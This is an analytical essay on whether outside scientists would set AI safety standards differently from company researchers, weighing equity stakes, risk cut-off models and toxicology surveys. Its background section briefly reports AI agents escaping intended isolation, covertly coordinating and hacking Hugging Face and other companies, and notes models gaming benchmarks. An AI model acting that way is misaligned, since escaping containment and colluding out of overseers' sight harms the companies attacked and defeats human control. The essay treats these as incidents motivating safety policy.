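# Would outside scientists set AI safety standards differently from company researchers?

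## The argument and its five premises

The companies that build the most capable AI models still decide largely for themselves how safe a model must be before they train, use or release it. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that if scientists from outside the companies took part, the industry would probably arrive at standards with "very different tradeoffs between safety and speed". She reasoned that a catastrophic loss of control over AI would harm outside scientists too, but that they have much less to gain than company employees from going faster.

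Cotra makes the claim in a few sentences of a post mainly about third-party evaluators, organisations outside a developer that test its models or investigate its safety practices. She wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, a norm she calls evidence transparency, and she sees three benefits. Rival companies could learn from each other in enough detail to copy what works. Outside scientists, who now know too little to contribute much to a discussion of standards, could join it. Readers could tell a competent evaluator from a lenient one. The claim about safety and speed supports the second benefit, and Cotra gives no data for it in the post. She also mentions that outsiders come from a different milieu and may see things freshly, a separate reason that would hold even if nobody had money at stake.

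Cotra has a professional interest in this argument. She works on loss-of-control risk at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, and earlier led the technical AI safety programme at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, according to an interview with her, *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026). In an earlier post, *total research transparency would be nice* (2026), she described METR's job as prototyping a transparency regime for AI companies, so METR would gain standing if the industry took her advice. She writes that her views are not her employer's, and the third benefit she describes would also open METR's work to criticism.

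The post followed a summer in which AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks on a computer, repeatedly acted without authorisation. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cotra and two co-authors reconstructed the attack in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them worked together on the break-in. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had also hacked companies from supposedly secure environments. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, according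 to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow the growth of capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that when a model scores well on a benchmark, it is hard to know whether training merely taught it to game the test.

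### An estimate, a cut-off and a rule

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The Hugging Face attack did not go that far. A safety standard is a shared technical rule for what a developer must show or do before training, using or releasing a model. Unlike a company's own policy, it also restrains the company's competitors. A company researcher is a scientist or engineer at one of the companies building the most capable models. An outside scientist is any other researcher, whether at a university, a nonprofit or a public body, so METR's staff count as outsiders.

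Arguments about standards tend to mix an estimate of risk, a view of how much risk is acceptable, and a rule. Amodei's writing contains all three. He estimates that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in July could be capable of taking over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks progress should slow but continue, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable. He proposes that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they did. A reader could accept his estimate and still want a full stop, or agree with him about the pace but think the proposed checks worthless.

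A person's risk cut-off is the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the gains from going faster. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of catastrophe from a training run at 2 percent. If one has a cut-off of 3 percent and the other 0.5 percent, the first will want to go ahead and the second will not, even though they agree on the facts. Two other researchers might share a cut-off of 1 percent and still disagree about the run, because one estimates the risk at 0.2 percent and the other at 5 percent.

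A financial stake could affect either the cut-off or the risk estimate. An employee with valuable shares may knowingly accept more risk for the sake of speed, without misjudging the facts, which raises the cut-off. Or the employee may engage in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence, often unknowingly, so that it supports what one would like to be true. That lowers the estimate. Both lead to a looser rule, but they need different remedies. Better evidence can correct a biased estimate, but it will not make two people with different stakes want the same cut-off. If company researchers and outsiders disagree about the cut-off, publishing evidence would help only to the extent that it let outsiders argue for their own preferences. Cotra's word "tradeoffs" points mainly to the cut-off, since a safety-speed trade-off is the amount of delay or cost that people accept for a given reduction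 in risk.

### What the argument needs

Cotra does not set her argument out in steps. Written in full, it seems to need five premises:

1. Outside scientists share the harm from a loss of control but gain less from speed.
2. Stakes of this kind shape judgements about risk.
3. The outsiders who would take part are free of the companies' stakes.
4. They would know enough, and have enough say, to move a standard.
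5. They would move it in a common direction.

Each premise is plausible, but the incentive argument needs all five, which can make it look stronger than it is. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about 59 percent. These figures are not the probability of Cotra's conclusion, because the premises are probably not independent and outsiders might change a standard for other reasons, such as their different milieu.

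Testing Cotra's claim also requires a baseline, which should be the shared standard company researchers would write by themselves, compared with the one they would write with outsiders. No shared standard for loss-of-control risk exists yet, and what the companies do now is a poor substitute because they may move fast only in response to their rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. This is less than asking for a slowdown, but the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An engineer may help to ship a model early because a competitor would otherwise ship first, and still welcome a rule that held both back. Company researchers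 writing a shared standard by themselves might therefore produce something much more cautious than their employers' present conduct.

### What would count as evidence

In principle, the first premise can be tested by comparing what each group stands to gain from speed. It gains support if employees hold large stakes whose value depends on speed and outsiders hold few. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Gains that everybody shares weaken the premise. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. A professor with a sick parent has as much reason to hurry as an engineer does. Both groups can also fear foreign rivals. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs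 Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that senators at a US Senate hearing on 30 September split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, and scientists can worry about that whoever employs them. The larger these shared gains are compared with salaries and shares, the less the two groups' interests differ.

Company researchers do not all share one interest either. In her earlier post on research transparency, Cotra suggested that researchers at competing companies have perhaps "the best incentives" to call out a developer that breaks the rules. An employee gains when their own company moves quickly and when a rival is delayed. That makes employees good at policing each other's companies, but we can infer less from it about how strict a rule they would choose if it bound all of them equally.

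Cotra's view of the second premise rests on biases that everyone has, and has little to do with bad character. In her May 2026 essay *Science and speculation*, she described scientific institutions as built largely around the fact that everyone has such biases and conflicts of interest, meaning personal or institutional stakes that could bias a professional judgement. Norms such as peer review exist because nobody can verify personal virtue. The best evidence that stakes shape judgement would come from experiments that assign stakes at random, or from records of the same people before and after they acquired a stake. A difference of opinion between company researchers and outsiders is weaker evidence, since it may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joins or leaves a group rather than from how membership changes people. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast the future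 of AI at OpenAI, said in his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that he resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. His departure made OpenAI's staff slightly less worried on average and the outside world slightly more so, even though nobody had changed their mind because of a financial stake. If selection explains the difference, outsiders might still push for stricter rules, as Cotra concludes, but her explanation would be wrong and the effect might vanish with a different set of outsiders.

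Direct evidence also counts against the second premise, at least as it applies to estimates. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that experts without company ties are just as concerned as those with them, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. If he is right, stakes have not distorted estimates of the danger very much. His point hardly applies to cut-offs, because two groups can be equally worried and still differ in how much speed they would give up.

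The third premise concerns only the few outside scientists who would get a seat. The relevant facts are their funding, shareholdings, consulting work, past and future jobs, and friendships. According to Moody, METR accepts no donations from employees of frontier AI companies and took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. But *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a different complaint, that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. Such a tie would presumably favour caution. It gives critics grounds to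 doubt an evaluator's neutrality, but it falls outside the third premise, which covers only ties that give someone a stake in a company's speed.

Cotra concedes that half of the fourth premise is not yet true, because outsiders lack the information to argue about standards on equal terms. She proposes evidence transparency as the remedy. The other half is that outsiders have a say in the standards. Amodei's plan gives embedded evaluators, third-party evaluators with continuing access inside a company, the important job of checking whether a developer keeps its commitments. But it leaves the common standards to the companies, coordinating with each other and with government support where the law requires it. Outsiders could therefore check compliance for years without changing any standard. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself in this way, and Gyges adds that METR has no authority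 over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke. A draft rule that changed after outsiders objected, with a record of what changed and why, would be good evidence for the premise. Cases in which developers listened to outsiders and then published the same draft would count against it.

Cotra writes that the standards would be "very different" and never says "stricter", though the reasoning implies stricter, because people who gain less from speed should accept more delay. Outside scientists do not all favor more delay. Cotra cites the newsletter *AI As a Normal Technology*, formerly *AI Snake Oil*, which argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. She disagrees with its writers on the substance but has some sympathy for the point. They and Kokotajlo would be unlikely to draft the same rule. Other critics blame the 2026 hacks on lapses in the companies'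 security, as *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) notes. A person who holds that view might demand much more secure test environments and have no opinion on the pace of research. Company researchers also sometimes ask for delay. Ortutay records that OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September over safety concerns that its own researchers had voiced.

A good test of the fifth premise would be to ask both groups about the same concrete proposals, such as a required delay or a required test, and compare the whole spread of answers. Comparing average levels of worry would not be enough. If outsiders lean towards stricter rules but vary widely, the standard will depend heavily on which of them the companies or the government invite.

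## What each group gains and loses from faster development

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth $1.5 trillion and its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion of that, or roughly $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*. At least 400 early hires stood to be worth $100 million or more. No university pays its scientists like this, so company researchers clearly seem to gain more from faster development than outsiders do. It is less clear how much of the money depends on speed, and whether it depends on the speed of one company or of the whole industry.

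### What company researchers gain

The Anthropic average is a poor guide to a typical researcher's holdings, because the prospectus it comes from gives only totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) bases the average on the offer price multiplied by the number of shares that staff hold as options (rights to buy at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (shares they receive after staying long enough). The restricted units make up more than a third of the pool, and employees still had to work longer to collect them. The figure also ignores taxes and the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options.

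Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, reported that OpenAI gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay. This is the best figure for OpenAI, but it covers a year's pay rather than total holdings. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* cites a comparison with 18 other large technology companies in which OpenAI's average was 34 times what such companies typically paid before going public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, draws a salary of $76,000 and owns no equity, so owning shares is not his reason for wanting to move fast.

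These holdings have grown quickly. In February, Anthropic planned to let staff sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). That was less than a quarter of its value nine months later. OpenAI's reported valuation was about $500 billion in October 2025. By November 2026 it was $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). An employee whose company had stopped for a year while its rivals carried on would probably have missed much of this growth. Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its prospectus. EconoTimes also reported that the company disclosed that safeguards against model theft had delayed its frontier training by more than a month, and that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect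 revenue growth.

Company researchers have other reasons to want speed. Helping to train the best model in the world raises their standing in the field and lets them work on problems that few others can, with computing power no university can afford. But these rewards give people inside a company conflicting interests. When OpenAI moved resources to safety in August, it presumably took interesting work from some teams and gave it to others.

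Belief in the mission is harder to classify. A researcher who joined because AI might cure diseases will see delay as harming the sick. One who joined because a careful company should lead will mind delay mainly if a careless rival gets ahead. Both can feel this way without owning shares, and Anthropic reportedly tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Kokotajlo, who has given talks to employees of the AI companies since he left OpenAI, told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that these employees keep having the same internal discussion: "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?"

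### What outside scientists gain

Outside scientists gain from faster development mostly as everybody else does, through better medicine and a richer economy. They also get better research tools, and more grant money is available for studying AI. Since November they have been able to buy Anthropic shares like anyone else, but a professor with a few thousand dollars in the stock stands to gain far less than an early employee.

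Faster development also has drawbacks for outside scientists. A university group may spend a year studying a model that nobody uses any more by the time the results come out. Some outsiders would gain from strict standards, because a rule requiring independent tests would create work for the testers.

A loss of control that kills everyone or leaves people with no say over their future would harm both groups, and forty-four million dollars would not protect anyone from it. Any difference between the groups therefore lies in what they gain when things go well.

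### A risk cut-off for each person

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth from AI. The method of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, can be cut down to fit one person. Set the value of being dead at zero and call the value of the person's remaining life v. Going faster adds U to that value if all goes well, but with probability d it leads to a catastrophe that kills them. Speed is worth the gamble when

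(1 − d)(v + U) > v, which is the same as d < U/(v + U).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the person's risk cut-off.

Jones takes v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, to be 6. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is roughly six times average consumption, which is about $40,000 a year.

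U depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and U = ln g, where g is the factor by which consumption rises. Many economists think extra money loses its value faster than that. With a risk aversion of 2, another standard assumption, U = 1 − 1/g for someone who starts at average consumption, so U stays below 1 however much consumption rises.

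If faster development raised an outsider's consumption by 5 percent and tripled an employee's, then with log utility the outsider's U would be 0.049 and the cut-off would be 0.049/6.049, or about 0.8 percent. The employee's U would be 1.099 and the cut-off about 15.5 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, the cut-offs would be about 0.8 and 10 percent. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much either group's consumption depends on the speed of development, and a person's paper wealth can triple without their spending tripling. If the inputs are roughly right, though, the two would disagree about any risk between 1 and 10 percent even if they accepted the same evidence.

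A rough check in dollars supports the outsider's figure. Valuing a life at $10 million implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*). A 5 percent rise on $40,000 is $2,000 a year, or $80,000 over 40 years, which at that rate would compensate for a 0.8 percent risk of death.

The calculation so far assumes the employee cares about nobody else, which is unfair to most employees. Suppose instead that they put 10 percent of the weight on their own gain and 90 percent on society's gain, which is again 5 percent. Then U = 0.1 × ln 3 + 0.9 × ln 1.05 = 0.154, and the cut-off falls to about 2.5 percent, much closer to the outsider's but still three times as high. Most of this employee's U still comes from their own gain, despite its small weight, because that gain is so much larger than society's.

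Caring about others could lower the cut-off further, since a catastrophe would also prevent future generations from being born. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. In Jones's model, if AI does not make people live longer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives future generations nearly full weight. An employee who cares a lot about future generations might therefore be more cautious than an outsider who thinks only of people alive today.

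### What closes the gap

The same formula gives very different answers for other employees and other outsiders:

| Person | Cut-off, log utility | Cut-off, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider whose consumption rises 5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Employee whose consumption triples | 15.5% | 10% |
| The same employee, with 90% of the weight on society's 5% gain | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Employee already spending ten times the average, who triples it | 11.7% | 1.0% |
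| Employee already spending ten times the average, who gains 20% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Outsider who expects consumption to double | 10.4% | 7.7% |

Wealth makes people more careful in this model, because a rich person has a better life to lose and gets less from each extra dollar. Jones also infers that the poor should be more willing to gamble on AI than the rich. A fortune of $44 million could fund ten times average consumption, or $400,000 a year, at a return of less than 1 percent. If an employee consuming that much would gain another 20 percent from faster development, their cut-off is below the outsider's with a risk aversion of 2 but above it with log utility. Whether the newly rich employee would accept more or less risk than the outsider therefore depends on which of these two textbook assumptions holds.

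What employees gain from faster development also depends on whether they have sold their shares. Anthropic's non-founder staff could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Even if they sell the maximum, they will still hold more than half of their stock, and its value will depend on how the company does. OpenAI is still private, and Altman has said it will not go public in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. But it has let staff sell shares. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) states that more than 600 current and former employees took part in a sale in October 2025, and that about 75 of them reached its limit of $30 million each. More money would do little for those 75 people compared with a colleague who joined last spring, so they and the colleague could reasonably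 want different rules.

Many of the very rich do not plan to spend the money on themselves. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds a stake worth about $19.9 billion and has pledged to give away 80 percent of it. Personal spending adds less to a person's life as it grows, but a second billion dollars given to a good cause may do nearly as much as the first. Founders who think this way could keep wanting the share price to rise long after they have everything they want for themselves, so it seems wrong to count the pledges simply as a reduction in their stake.

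Outsiders can also have high cut-offs. An outsider who expects AI to double their consumption accepts a risk of 7.7 or 10.4 percent, in the same range as for the employee whose consumption triples. Optimism about the technology therefore affects the cut-off about as much as a large shareholding does.

Medical advances could close most of the remaining gap. A longer life is the same kind of good as a lower risk of death, so it does not lose value as extra money does. In one of Jones's scenarios, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year, and the acceptable risk is 4.9 percent with a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. For the two people above, with log utility, lengthening everyone's remaining life by a tenth would raise the outsider's cut-off from 0.8 to 9.8 percent and the employee's from 15.5 to 23.2 percent. Doubling everyone's remaining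 life would raise the cut-offs to about 50 and 58 percent. The employee's cut-off would then be about 1.2 times the outsider's, compared with nineteen times when money was the only gain.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, takes this reasoning much further. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would increase people's expected lifespans as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent.

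Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk, given that people die in the meantime. Someone with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in a given year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 2.5 percentage points. A reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough for a healthy 20-year-old, while someone ill who can expect ten more years would need about 10 points. Bostrom therefore expects people who are old, sick or poor to want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

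In this calculation, age and health affect what a person gains from faster development far more than their employer does, which is a problem for Cotra's first premise. A 70-year-old professor could have more reason to hurry than a 28-year-old engineer with several million dollars. Company researchers are probably younger than the senior scientists whom governments and companies often invite onto panels. If so, the age difference works against Cotra's argument.

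I doubt many professors would reason like this. Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people alive today, and the online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a full judgement would have to include other important factors. The gain also depends on AI delivering the medicine. An older person who thinks the danger is large and near has good reason to prefer waiting. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

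### One company's pace and a rule for all

For employees of a company in a race, how fast their own company should go is a separate question from how fast everyone should go. The cut-offs combine the two into a single measure of speed. The table below shows why the answers can differ. It gives the payoffs to two companies, with company A's first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
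| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful.

An employee of A may hold shares that rise and fall with A's payoff. If A alone becomes careful, the employee's payoff drops from 2 to 1. If a binding rule makes both companies careful, it rises from 2 to 3. The employee can therefore consistently and sincerely vote against restraint at work and sign a public appeal for a common rule, as signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* may in effect have done. Self-interest is enough to explain both choices. In this table, however, a company will obey the rule only if the penalty for breaking it is greater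 than 1.

Company researchers made this case long before the current race. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argued that competition gives companies less reason to invest in safety, and that many would prefer a lower level of risk if they could get there together. They thought cooperation more likely when developers trust each other, when everyone gains a lot from cooperating and loses a lot from a race, when a company that cooperates alone loses little, and when a company that cheats gains little. In the table, the last two conditions mean raising the 1 and lowering the 4. The researchers also acknowledged that arriving first may give little advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research. If rushing while the other company was careful were worth less than 3, two companies that trusted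 each other could stay careful without any rule.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies progressing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out the stakes of all three. In the model, companies that race finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they are instead bound to a common pace, which they choose to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent.

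The companies in Gan's model care only about their own money. Gan leaves out consumers' gains and the public's losses. Even so, the industry in the model wants to go almost four times slower than it does.

A month of delay hurts a company much more when it is racing than when all companies follow a common rule. Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard, a running total of risk over the whole period. A racing company will accept another month of delay only if it lowers that total by at least 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience for profits, 0.005 from each company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 from the fear of losing the prize to a rival. Under a common rule, all companies arrive together and delay does not change their odds of winning. Only the impatience remains, so the industry accepts the extra month if it lowers the total by at least 0.0025.

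The average Anthropic employee's $44 million stake can illustrate these formulas, though the results shouldn't be taken literally. If Anthropic alone is a year late, its chance of winning falls from 33 to about 17 percent, and the expected value of the stake drops by about 27 percent, or $12 million. If all three companies are a year late, the loss is about 3 percent, or $1.3 million. Both figures ignore the value of the added safety. The employee therefore has much more to lose if their own company falls behind than if the whole industry slows down. In practice, a common delay would cost the employee more than $1.3 million, because a slower Anthropic would have more trouble paying for the $900.9 billion that EconoTimes reports it has committed to infrastructure, and foreign developers outside the rule would catch up.

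An average outsider with 40 years left to live has about a 0.002 chance of dying in any given month. If that person expects AI to bring the long lives Bostrom describes, they would accept a month of delay only if it lowered the hazard by about 0.002, which is close to the industry's figure of 0.0025. An outsider who expects AI only to raise consumption by 5 percent would accept the same delay for a far smaller reduction. So once a rule binds everybody, people's hopes for medicine could matter more than where they work.

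Gan's numbers are less reliable than the logic behind them. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the value of a head start at whatever level would make companies race as fast as the example assumes. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it cannot show that competition is that strong. Waiting also helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. Without that progress, neither racing companies nor a common rule would slow development, because delay would only add months of exposure.

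Employees may lose little under a common rule that doesn't also cover speed, but such a rule may change little. In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on pace. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. Even if every company in the model had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the companies would also put more into capabilities in response.

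The payoff table includes only one cautious option, though real rules can vary in strictness. Company researchers might agree on a standard much stricter than current practice but still accept a risk of 2.5 percent, where outsiders would insist on 0.8 percent. Cotra's first premise supports such a gap.

### Rules that burden smaller rivals

Employees may also support a rule because it could weaken their company's competitors and raise its share price. Suppose a standard requires an audit that costs $20 million a year. A company worth $1.5 trillion could easily afford this, while a start-up with a budget of $50 million might have to close or sell itself. The large company would then have one fewer competitor without having slowed its own development. A rule against releasing model weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own computers, could have a similar effect. Mills notes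 that the leading companies have to keep customers from switching to providers of models with released weights, which can be cheaper to run.

A self-serving rule can still reduce risk. In Gan's model, the pressure to race grows with the number of competitors. With two companies, development takes about 28 months and carries a 53 percent chance of catastrophe; with three, the figures are 18 months and 75 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when too many firms compete, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them, and that consolidation leaves society better off in some circumstances. It would also benefit the surviving companies' shareholders, so an employee's support for a rule doesn't show whether they want less danger or less competition.

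An audit with a fixed cost burdens small developers most, while a limit on the largest training runs restricts the biggest companies first. Outsiders without shares have no financial reason to prefer the audit. If both groups were equally worried about a loss of control, but company researchers favoured audits and outsiders favoured limits on the largest runs, that would be fairly good evidence that their stakes had shaped their choice.

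## How incentives have shaped risk judgements in other fields

Chemical companies, nuclear laboratories and drug makers have paid scientists for decades to judge the dangers of their products, and other researchers have long studied how this affects the scientists' judgements. Most of this research supports Cotra's second premise, that having a stake in the outcome shapes how people judge risk. It is much less clear how a stake does this, and bringing in outsiders would correct some kinds of distortion but not others.

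### Four routes from a stake to a judgement

Suppose a toxicologist at a chemical company finds tumours in rats that ate one of its products. She may look harder for flaws in this experiment than in one that found no tumours, which is motivated reasoning. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, and called this moral seduction. Or she may have applied for the job partly because she already thought most chemicals harmless, which is a selection effect. The company might also publish three experiments that found no tumours but not hers. This selective reporting misleads even readers who have no stake in the result. Her manager may also tell her to soften her conclusions. Under such direct pressure, she knowingly writes something other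 than what she thinks.

If a chemical company's scientist moved to a university, the company's pressure on her would stop at once, though a confidentiality agreement could prolong it. The company's unpublished experiments would stay unpublished. Her motivated reasoning would probably fade, but slowly if she kept her shares and her old friends. The selection effect would remain, because she would still have the same opinion of chemicals.

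The remedies differ too. Legal protection for staff who speak up would reduce direct pressure, and a duty to publish every result would reduce selective reporting. Neither remedy requires putting an outsider on a standards committee. Motivated reasoning and selection effects are better reasons to invite different people, but of those two, only motivated reasoning would support Cotra's premise.

### Surveys of scientists by employer

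The closest parallel to a comparison of company and outside AI researchers is probably a survey of American toxicologists that Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic published in 1992. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology completed the questionnaire. Those who worked in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

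The same three researchers then repeated the survey abroad with new colleagues. For *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues wrote to all 490 members of the Canadian society in 1993 and got 150 replies. For *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996), they wrote to all 857 members of the British society in 1994 and got 312. The table gives the percentage of each group who agreed with two statements. One was that if a study shows a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The other was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's.

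| | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in animals means cancer in humans, US | 22 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Same statement, Canada | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Same statement, Britain | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| Animal reactions predict human ones, Canada | 68.2 | 71.7 | 68.4 |
| Same statement, Britain | 51.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

On the cancer statement, the gap between industry and universities was 27 points in the United States, and smaller in the later surveys, at 16 points in Canada and 10 in Britain. Neither of the later gaps is convincing by itself. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so chance alone would produce a 16-point gap roughly one time in eight. For the British gap, the figure is about one in six. But all three surveys found a gap in the same direction, which is harder to attribute to chance.

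The toxicologists' answers to the two statements look like motivated reasoning, in which an unwelcome result lowers confidence in a method that people otherwise accept. In Canada, toxicologists in industry trusted animal tests in general about as much as academics did, but when the test had found cancer, agreement fell by 26 points in industry and by 13 in universities. In Britain, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general more than academics did, but trusted them less than academics did when the test had found cancer. People who simply doubted animal tests would have disagreed with both statements.

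The drop in confidence may have an innocent explanation, because an expert could sensibly trust animal tests in general but distrust the cancer tests. Of all the British toxicologists, 85.5 percent thought that animal cancer studies overestimate the danger to humans because some cancers appear only at high doses. Confidence fell among British government toxicologists too, by 15 points, although they had no product to sell.

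Slovic and colleagues warned in both later surveys that toxicologists with different employers also differed in many other ways. Those in industry had more experience of testing products, and academics had less experience of assessing risks, so the industry group may have been less worried partly because they knew more. Women rated almost every hazard as more dangerous than men did, and they made up 38.1 percent of the British academics but only 22.9 percent of those in industry. British academics were also at least 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to call suntanning and alcohol a moderate or high risk, even though few chemical companies make money from suntanning. At least part of the gap therefore probably comes from differences between the people who take each kind of job.

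Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, addressed one of these problems by separating a scientist's employer from their field. They compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more danger than physicists, chemists and engineers. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government tended to see more danger than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories. The groups also differed in how willing they were to impose risks on people who had not agreed to them. This is one of the few signs in this literature that where scientists work is associated with how much risk they find acceptable, as well as how much they see.

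The sample was good for its time. It appears to be the one Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues drew from members of a general scientific association in Colorado and New Mexico for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, since the numbers of replies match exactly. They reported response rates of 67 and 75 percent, about twice those of the toxicologists. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for that work.

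Federal scientists belonged to the calmer group even though they earned nothing from nuclear power. Both states had large federal sites that made or used nuclear materials, and some of the scientists presumably worked at them. Being close to their employer's mission seems to have influenced scientists' judgements, either alongside profit or instead of it. A scientist at an agency whose task is to win a technological race might judge the technology's risks much as a company researcher would, although Cotra counts scientists at public bodies as outsiders.

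Nobody knows for certain how much cancer very small doses of radiation cause. A later survey, *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006), gave scientists three possibilities: that doses below some threshold do almost no harm, that harm is proportional to the dose, or that small doses do disproportionate harm. It asked separately which was most likely to be true and which a regulator should assume when setting a safety standard. The respondents with a master's degree or doctorate were 872 staff of national laboratories and 865 members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear programmes.

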